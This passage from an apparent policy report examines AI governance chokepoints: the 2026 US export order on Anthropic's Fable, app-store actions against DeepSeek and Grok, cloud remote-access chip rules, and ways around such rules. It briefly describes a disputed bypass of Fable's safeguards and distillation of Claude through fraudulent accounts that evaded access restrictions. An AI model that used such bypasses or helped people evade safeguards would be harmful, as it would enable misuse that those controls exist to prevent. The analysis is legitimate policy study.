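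OpenAI was already being more cautious. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. Chief executive Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration reportedly approved a general release on 8 July. These details come from the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In it, Conner, who also wrote about these arrangements for Lawfare, argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models by influencing the standards they must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them.

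The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Developers the government hasn't briefed therefore can't tell what it will ask of them, and foreign customers can't tell how long they may have to wait for a new model.

These measures differ in legal force. The June letter imposed a licensing requirement in the strict sense. OpenAI followed a request, and no published rule would have punished it for refusing. The framework is also formally voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, warns that the framework could miss important models if major developers declined to take part.

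In practice, few developers are likely to decline the voluntary review after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In *License to Model* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review can be when the government has just applied export controls to a leading model. This pressure can reasonably be called "de facto licensing", but it differs from the training licences that ControlAI and others propose. The United States acted as the country of development, but it controlled release and access. Anthropic needed no permission to train Fable, and the framework wouldn't stop a company from starting a dangerous training run. A ban on foreign access also wouldn't have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased model.

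### Countries without a say

A bank in Madrid that started using Fable on 9 June lost access three days later. Neither the bank nor the Spanish government had any part in the decision, and Lutnick's letters gave them no way to appeal. Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the shutdown came as the G7 countries were meeting. Leaders who met Trump in Evian that week could complain to him in person, but this diplomatic access gave them no right to be heard.

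The licence requirement applied to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose, with no exemption even for close allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but if the British government had wanted to do its own check of Amazon's findings on Fable, Anthropic would have needed the US government's permission to help.

The order also exposed a weakness in market-access rules. Threatening to shut a developer out of a market has no effect if the developer's own government has already forbidden it to sell there. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU but can't make a company supply one. If it demanded access to a model for testing while the US government forbade all foreign access, an American developer couldn't obey both. That conflict didn't arise in June, because the Commission's powers over model providers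 began only in August.

Reynolds argues that compulsory testing could make Britain lose access to the best models. The events of June weaken that argument, because Britain had no compulsory tests then and lost access to Fable anyway. Ministers could still make things worse by passing a law that developers dislike, but good relations with developers won't protect Britain from an American export order.

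Other countries can reduce this dependence, though not cheaply. A government could negotiate guaranteed access with Washington, as Leicht's advice on joint negotiations would suggest, or keep a second supplier ready. It could also rely on open-weight models, since nobody can switch off a copy already on a local server. Running Fable in a Frankfurt data centre would not have helped, because the order covered foreign users wherever they were.

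Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions may help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. This gives Washington a reason to restrict access sparingly. But China has reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to its own best models. If it did, countries that had switched to Chinese suppliers could keep the weights they had downloaded but might not get the next version. A company cut off by both the United States and China would have few good alternatives.

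### Who should be able to block a model

Despite its faults, the June order shut off two models worldwide within hours, which no market country could have done. If a hosted model really were helping people make a pathogen, residents of other countries would want its developer's government to have that power.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power days before the letter arrived. In the essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessors found the risks unacceptable, and he asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, Anthropic repeated that it supported a power to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, also accepts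 that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

An export order is a poor way to use this power because it restricts access based on whether a user is foreign, not whether the model is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable, including any who wanted to attack a hospital's computers. People abroad would still have been exposed to those attacks.

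The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of goods with serial numbers. This is persuasive for weights that are already public, but it goes too far for a hosted model, because the developer can turn off the service. However, Anthropic couldn't turn it off for foreigners alone.

Several bills in Congress would provide a more suitable power. Besides the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft, Conner mentions an AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June, Commerce would have had to show an imminent catastrophic risk, a much higher standard than showing that a safeguard could be bypassed. Commerce might have met that standard if Sacks's account of the weakness is correct, but should have failed if Anthropic's is. A provisional order under the bill could last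 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable was unavailable, so a time limit alone would not have prevented Anthropic's customers from losing access.

Secrecy makes favouritism easier. Conner imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's political answers. These cases are hypothetical, but unpublished rules would make real ones hard to detect. The libertarian Cato Institute fears that, even without favouritism, laboratories will constantly have to guess what officials might do next.

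Conner would require the government to disclose any restriction, let companies challenge it in court and perhaps allow Congress to override it. Anthropic wants the same rules for all frontier developers. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The rating would depend partly on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do and how easily someone could turn it into an attack. Such a scale could have narrowed the June dispute, since Anthropic's main claim was that weaker models could do the same things. But if a government adopted the scale unchanged, companies would be writing the test for recalling their own products.

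Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends that officials use any threshold, whether published or classified, only to decide which models to examine. They would then consider each model's dangerous abilities, any later changes to it, how widely people use it and whether its weights are public. That would be fairer than treating one successful bypass as proof that a model is unsafe.

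The government has a legitimate reason to keep some evidence secret, because publishing a way round a safeguard would help attackers. It could still show the evidence to a judge in private and publish the legal grounds for its order. An early court ruling would help more than an override by Congress, which would probably come too late to matter in an 18-day dispute.

Published rules would also benefit foreign customers, but Spain and Britain would still have no hearing of their own even if Anthropic got a fair one. Congress could at least let allied governments' testing institutes keep access while a model is suspended. In June, that would have allowed Britain's institute to test the disputed weakness itself.

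## App stores and cloud providers as points of enforcement

The US government could shut off Fable with one letter because Anthropic is an American company. A government that objects to a foreign model may find that the developer has no local office or doesn't reply. It can then give orders to a chokepoint, an intermediary through which much access to AI passes. There are few of these. Most people outside China get their phone apps from Apple or Google, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the world's cloud computing market. These companies have staff, offices and customers in most large countries, so they can't ignore a fine the way Clearview did. They also seldom lose much by dropping one app or customer.

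### DeepSeek in the app stores

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its chatbot was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The app sent users' conversations to servers in China. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante used its urgent powers under the GDPR to order the companies behind the app to stop processing Italian users' data.

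DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the Garante's order, so the order can't have caused the removal, although the Garante's questions may have. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. No quick settlement returned the app to the stores. DeepSeek evidently still had Italian users, since Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 about the company's warnings that its answers could be false. The authority closed that case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings.

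South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek. Its Personal Information Protection Commission, acting under the country's privacy law, recommended a pause, and DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads from 15 February 2025. The company admitted that it had neglected Korean privacy rules when it launched, and appointed a local representative. Again, the website and existing copies of the app kept working, and the commission could only advise people not to type in personal information. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, including prompts sent to a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek rewrote its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

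In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop sending Germans' data to China, meet the GDPR's conditions for doing so, or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to examine such notices promptly. The notice did not oblige them to remove the app, but a platform that wrongly rejects a notice risks becoming liable for the content. Google said it was reviewing the notice. By the end of 2025 neither company had announced a removal. DeepSeek's website would have stayed available even if they had removed the app.

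South Korea's suspension worked best because DeepSeek wanted to return to the app stores and the commission had told it what to change. In Italy and Berlin, DeepSeek at first disputed the law or ignored the regulator's request. An app store can keep an uncooperative company from gaining new phone users, but it can't make the company handle existing users' data properly.

In all three cases, the authorities objected on privacy grounds to where users' conversations were sent. None assessed whether R1 could help someone attack a bank or make a pathogen. In the same week as the Italian order, Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 on their own clouds. Customers who used it there sent nothing to DeepSeek, so the privacy objection no longer applied, but they still had access to the same model.

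China has used app stores to enforce rules written for AI. Shortly before China's measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told their developers they needed a permit. This is the closest precedent for a market-access rule that relies on app stores.

### The Grok dispute

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images, many of which appeared publicly on X. On 9 January three Democratic US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until X fixed the problem. They cited the stores' own rules, which forbid such material, and pointed out that both companies had quickly removed apps for reporting sightings of immigration agents a few months earlier, after complaints from the Trump administration.

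Apple and Google left X and Grok in their stores during the dispute. X limited some image requests to paying users on the day of the senators' letter, and on 14 January said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok on their national networks, though they restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised improvements. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act two weeks later. Because these events overlapped, nobody can tell how much the pressure on the stores contributed to X's changes.

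Regulators needed an intermediary less in this case than with DeepSeek, because X has revenue in Britain and the EU and they could investigate it directly. Removing the app would also have stopped new users from installing a whole social network because of one feature, which people could still have used on the web. If a service defies Britain's Online Safety Act, however, Ofcom can ask a court to order app stores or internet providers to restrict access to it.

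### Cloud companies as landlords

Cloud companies can act much earlier than app stores because many developers train their models on rented computers. A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but usually not what the customer is computing. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, but that they have the technical ability to do so.

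In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report any transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would have provided no information about most frontier training in the United States.

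The proposal relied on two executive orders. Trump's order of January 2021 covered customer identification, and Biden's order of October 2023 added the reports on AI training. Commerce had not finished the rule when Biden left office. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the main basis for the reports, but he left his own order in force. No final rule followed, and in May 2026 Tan still described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel to American computing power.

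ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an estimate with a wide range and argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies identify their customers. Requiring cloud companies to identify and report their customers is also one of the least intrusive ways to regulate AI development.

Customer identification has since returned as a condition of buying chips. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January sets terms for licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The licence applicant must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including users whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

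### Renting American chips abroad

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips could rent them in another country through cloud services. This was legal because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long held that cloud services were not exports, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

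Chinese companies used this freedom openly. According to Tan, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 through a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Industry sources told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many companies train abroad, where they can get more computing power, and run the finished models at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, 2026). Contracted data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that by the end of 2026 China could have remote access to computing power equal to about a million H100 chips, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million (EconoTimes,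 *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

Moonshot's Kimi K3 made Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips overseas a political problem. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get round export controls. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that BIS had since begun to map how Chinese companies legally rented chips overseas. By early November Chinese companies were hurrying to rent more chips before the rules changed, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026).

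The new rule took effect on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it in detail. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

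Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure used in export controls:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800, and roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At full speed, that many chips would need a year and a half for the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run in the earlier example. Real runs reach perhaps 40% of full speed, so the training would take nearly four years. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run or fine-tune models, but not enough to train a leading one in a reasonable time.

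If a Malaysian data centre wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, the supplier needs a licence because Alibaba is headquartered in China and the chips together score 15.8 million. If the subsidiary rents 500 in Malaysia and 500 in Thailand, the two sites count together if the operator has networked them to work as a unit. Renting the same chips to a Malaysian bank doesn't trigger the requirement, even if the bank has Chinese customers. If Alibaba's subsidiary later takes over the bank's chips, the change of use can require a licence.

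INF Tech's 2,300 chips would also be over the threshold, with a combined score about seven times the limit if each scored 36,000, as Nvidia's B200 does. Tan thinks they were enough to fine-tune frontier models but far too few to train new ones. Whether they were too few depends on what counts as frontier. At 40% of full speed, they could finish the example run in about 200 days, and that run is well above the EU's threshold.

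The rule separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports on the shipments. These reports must be monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. There is also an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

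The BIS rule still applies only when a chip is moved or transferred, but it also restricts who may use the chip afterwards. BIS has not declared that renting out a computer is itself an export. Tying the restriction to the chip gives Washington more legal certainty than it had in June, when it treated access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export. It also appears to leave a gap, because a chip sold to an American company for a data centre in Texas is never exported. Tan warned before the rule that controls on foreign data centres alone would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both foreign and American data centres, but it was still a bill in early December. American agencies can at least monitor data centres in Texas more easily than those in Johor.

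### What the rule can achieve

Supporters argue that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip to a company that can rent the same chip in a nearby country. Tan also gives the arguments against restricting cloud access. The United States can cut off access only once, so it may want to save the threat for a more dangerous moment. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025. Data centres in Southeast Asia might buy Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, although China currently has few to spare. American intelligence agencies might also lose a way to see what Chinese developers are doing.

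The rule gives the United States some power over training in other countries, which a market country lacks, but its more basic limitation as a safety measure is that it sorts customers by headquarters rather than by how carefully they work. An American developer could run a reckless training experiment in the same Malaysian building without a licence for remote access. To make AI safer, the licence would need conditions such as protecting the weights and testing the model, and those conditions would have to apply to every tenant with enough chips.

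Host countries also have little say. According to Stan, Commerce has warned governments that if they tolerate evasion, they should expect import restrictions or further licence requirements. The threat resembles Trager and colleagues' plan to use trade to make governments supervise AI developers, but here one government sets the standard and decides who has met it.

The Trump administration was divided over the rule. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the government also skipped the usual public consultation. Comments are open until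 19 January 2027, two months after companies had to start complying.

### Hosts and model hubs

Cloud companies also run finished models for customers, so they can enforce rules on release and use. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A cloud host is a promising chokepoint because it can remove a model from its catalogue or block dangerous requests even if a foreign developer ignores regulators.

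The size of the best open-weight models makes hosts more important. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Caijing. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s. Few people have such equipment at home, so most users need someone else to run the model. If the United States banned Kimi K3, it could cut off many American businesses by ordering a few dozen hosts to stop running it. This kind of control would not work on a model that fits on a laptop.

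Model hubs such as Hugging Face can delete a model or make people identify themselves before they download it. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times. A hub therefore does the most good if it acts before a model becomes popular, but that is also when there is the least evidence of what the model can do. Hubs could hold back the largest new models for a short period of testing, but a developer that did not want to wait could publish the weights on its own website.

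### Comparing the chokepoints

The four chokepoints differ in how much access they cover, how fast they work, what errors they produce, and whether they affect training or use.

| Chokepoint | Access covered | Speed | Main risk of overreach | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App store | New phone users, but not the website | Days | Removing a whole app for one fault | Consumer use |
| Cloud company as landlord | Training on rented chips, but not on a developer's own | Months to set up, then before or during a run | Refusing lawful customers because of their nationality | Training |
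| Cloud company as host | Most use of very large open-weight models, and some use of closed ones | Hours or days | Cutting off harmless uses along with dangerous ones | Use, mainly by businesses |
| Model hub | The easiest downloads, but not copies already made | Hours | Keeping weights from researchers | Spread of weights |

Removing a consumer chatbot from app stores is often enough to address everyday harms. It doesn't protect everybody, but the developer loses new users, and South Korea used that pressure to get better privacy terms in ten weeks. An incomplete barrier is much less useful for stopping a determined group from making a pathogen with AI, because the group needs only one working copy of a model and can avoid the store by using a browser.

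Unlike app stores, cloud providers can act before a dangerous model exists, because they rent out the computers used to train it. They can't do much about Google, which trains on its own computers, or about any other developer that owns its data centres. For these companies, chip sellers can fill the same role, since they know where large numbers of chips go. This benefits governments that control a chip seller. The United States can use Nvidia in this way, but Spain and Kenya have no comparable company.

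Hosts are the most useful point of enforcement for an ordinary market country, because many have local data centres or customers, and an order can name a particular model. They can also distinguish a hospital using a model to summarise notes from an anonymous customer asking for attack code, if the law allows them to inspect how customers use the model. A host in a country without such a rule can keep serving the model, so an order in one country mostly protects against misuse by people who won't look for a host elsewhere.

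### Private companies as judges

If governments rely on intermediaries to enforce the law, private companies end up deciding what it means. In her notice, Kamp asked Apple and Google to judge whether DeepSeek's data transfers broke the GDPR, a question that would normally go to a regulator or a court. A store may be liable for leaving an unlawful app up but loses very little by removing a lawful one, so it has an incentive to remove apps when in doubt.

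The November rule has already had effects beyond its wording. Nvidia's sellers have reportedly told "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they won't supply them if any capacity goes to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The law sets a threshold of about 760 H100s, but these sellers reportedly won't allow even one chip to be rented to a Chinese firm. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, similarly describes suppliers and investors pulling back from anything connected with China. If a neocloud turns away a Chinese start-up that wants 50 chips for a translation app, the start-up can't appeal to a regulator, because the decision was made by a company and not by an official.

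This caution is more understandable because the law is uncertain, and a seller who can't tell what officials will object to next year has good reason to avoid the whole market. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) assured bona fide data-centre operators who followed the existing rules that they didn't have to stop. Six months later, the new rule came with what Morrison Foerster call "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers had been legal.

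Informal requests are worse still, because a company that complies at once gives a judge little chance to decide whether officials coerced it. The Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. In October 2025, the US attorney general demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Apple did so without a court order.

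Defenders of chokepoints can reply that banks have long had to identify their customers and refuse suspicious ones, and that app stores already remove apps under private rules that no legislature approved. A law can make those decisions fairer. The Digital Services Act requires a store that removes an app to give the developer its reasons and a way to complain. The US law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban also publicly specified its targets and penalties. It set fines of $5,000 per user for app stores and hosts that violated it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, two days before it took effect. Even so, the law did not fully protect against political discretion, because Trump declined to enforce it, and Apple and Google restored the app within a month.

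The reply is convincing when an official makes the decision and the intermediary only carries it out. A government that wants a model removed should therefore issue a written order that the developer, the host and affected customers can challenge. This approach is harder to apply to customer checks because no agency can review every rental, but BIS could publish a list of checks and promise not to punish sellers who complete them honestly. Sellers would then have less reason to turn away the start-up with 50 chips.

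## How each kind of rule is evaded

DeepSeek's website kept working after its app left Italian app stores, and for a long time limits on chip sales didn't stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. Every kind of AI rule has gaps like these. How much a gap matters depends on who can use it, how much money or effort that takes, and how many do. Data on evasion is patchy because people who get around a rule seldom report it.

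### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The best evidence on how users respond to a blocked service comes from Italy. At the end of March 2023 the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there on 1 April. It returned four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the regulator's concerns. Rival chatbots stayed available throughout, as did GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

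Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used Italy's ban as a natural experiment. They compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France, using the public records of more than 8,000 people on the code-hosting site GitHub. In the first two working days of the ban, programmers in Italy who belonged to a company or other organisation became about 50% less likely to publish a finished version of their software, but they then recovered. The estimate depends on few events, because only about 2.4% of these programmers published one on a typical day. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

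The ban's effect on output is uncertain. Kreitmeir and Raschky did not find the halving again in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which replaces their first paper. The new paper covered more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison group. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' work, except that they became about a third less likely to close a reported bug or request on a given day. Less experienced programmers did slightly more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of it. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the ban, estimates that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% at first.

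The evidence that people looked for a way round the ban is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries, using Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of these searches, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points higher in Italy than the comparison predicted. The average gap for the week was 21 points. Italians' use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%, although ordinary use of Tor hardly changed. *Beyond Code* also reports a jump in VPN searches, which ended when the ban did.

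Neither study measures how many Italians actually reached ChatGPT, since a search doesn't show that someone connected, and few people use Tor. But a VPN costs a few euros a month and takes little skill, so almost any individual can use one. Employees have less freedom because, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices. This kind of block therefore probably restricts organisations such as banks much more than individuals such as students.

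The ban still changed OpenAI's behavior, even though Italians could get around it with a VPN. OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back and addressed the Garante's concerns within a month. VPN use did not relieve the pressure on the company to comply.

### Resellers and substitutes

A VPN helps one person at a time, but resellers can supply whole companies by opening many accounts with a developer and selling access to customers the developer would refuse. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, but in February 2026 it reported that Chinese AI companies had gained access to them through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller could replace it with another.

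The same trade could defeat a ban by a market country. If country B banned a hosted model, a firm in country C could lawfully buy access and resell it to people in B. The developer might not know, and B could punish the reseller only if the reseller had assets in B. Identity checks on customers make this more expensive, but they work only if the developer or its government wants them to.

Customers can also switch to another model. The day after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable in June, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as borderless. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order was hard to sustain while similar abilities were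 available elsewhere. That may partly explain why Commerce lifted the controls, but it did so only after Anthropic had made several promises about security.

A hospital in Madrid that replaced Fable with GLM-5.2 would have complied fully with the American order, and so would a criminal who did the same. While it lasted, the order kept foreign users from getting Fable itself. But if its purpose was to deny attackers a certain level of skill, they could get that skill from a good substitute without breaking any rule.

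### Products that stay out of Europe

Developers sometimes avoid a market's rules by not releasing their products there. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after discussions with Ireland's privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its new multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. Its Llama 3.2 licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to those models. The licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator from the Chinese company Tencent, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea.

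A market-access rule lets a company either meet its conditions or stay out, so a company that stays out is complying with the rule, not evading it. Europeans may be worse off without the product, but that is a drawback of the rule rather than a failure to enforce it. The drawback has been modest so far, judging by the Centre for the Governance of AI's figures on delayed and withheld releases.

Withdrawal becomes evasion when a company claims to have left a market but keeps doing business there, as when a developer forbids European use in its licence but knowingly takes money from customers in Paris. Open-weight models are harder to classify, because people in the EU can download them even if the licence forbids it. A developer that genuinely tried to exclude Europe has not evaded the rules when this happens, and the EU then places the duties on whoever builds the model into a product there.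 Meta's licence restricted European developers more than European users, who could still use products that other companies had built on the excluded Llama models.

### Moving the company or the training run

Opponents of training licences often predict that developers will move abroad. This prediction is largely untested, because no major AI country yet requires a licence to train a model. The closest evidence comes from companies that moved because of other rules.

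Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, while its American funding was under scrutiny because of US limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta then agreed to buy it. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese law, including export controls. Despite the move, the Chinese government still claimed authority over technology Manus had developed in China.

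Moving a training run is easier than moving a company. A developer that rents its computers can sign a contract with a data centre in another country, send the data there and leave its researchers at home. Some Chinese companies already train in Southeast Asia this way, though they do it to get better chips, not to avoid a licence. The developer mainly has to arrange the new contract, accept some delay and pay any increase in rent. A developer that has spent billions on its own data centres would lose much more by moving, because they would sit idle.

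A country can make it less useful to move development abroad by requiring a licence of every company headquartered there. The developer then has to move its headquarters too, and perhaps its staff. If the country also makes safe training a condition of sale, a company can avoid the rules only by leaving entirely and giving up its customers there. Few commercial developers would do that in the United States, though many might in a country the size of Belgium.

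### Models below the threshold

A training licence needs a threshold, and a capable model can fall below it without anybody trying to evade the law. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which the company built R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to better use of memory and to synthetic data (training material that computers generate), rather than to the most advanced chips. It accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. The controls led DeepSeek to use compute more efficiently, which made compute a worse measure of what a model can do.

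There is no well-documented case of a developer stopping just short of a threshold to avoid a law. Companies currently have little reason to, because crossing the threshold in California mostly means more paperwork. They would have a stronger incentive if crossing it required a licence that officials might refuse. The simplest way to stay under a threshold would be to train a model up to the limit and improve it afterwards, but California counts that later training. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a Biden administration rule on exporting model weights also counted it. The Trump administration later dropped the rule.

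### Sixteen million conversations with Claude

Distillation is harder to catch by counting operations. The most detailed allegations come from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

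No compute threshold would catch this, as a rough calculation shows. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on that text would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP already used to train it. At $15 per million tokens, a plausible price for a leading model, the text would cost $240,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

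The low price is slightly misleading, because a company needs a strong model of its own before another model's answers can improve it much. Distillation therefore mostly helps companies fairly close to the frontier. It lets them get round a developer's refusal to sell in their country and benefit from a licensed training run without applying for a licence. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards, since a company that collects answers about programming has no need to collect examples of the model refusing requests.

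Anthropic's figures call for some caution because the company competes with the firms it accused, it has long argued for stricter controls on exports to China, and outsiders can't check its account records. Its evidence shows what the companies asked Claude but not how much their models improved as a result.

The US officials' accusation that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Fable is weaker. Moonshot denies it and credits K3's abilities to its own innovations. Just Security calls the allegation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable "had no impact". The public had had access to Fable for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3, which supports Lambert's view. The timing doesn't rule out that Moonshot used older Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

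Just Security suggests that a developer with such a complaint take it to the International Trade Commission, an American agency that can block imports that infringe patents, copyright or trade secrets. The accused company would then have a proper chance to reply. An exclusion order could stop American businesses from buying Moonshot's service, but it could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

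### Smuggled chips

Regulators who want to license training have to know where large numbers of chips are. Smuggling breaks export controls, and it also undermines licensing, because a data centre full of smuggled chips is unlikely to register with any regulator.

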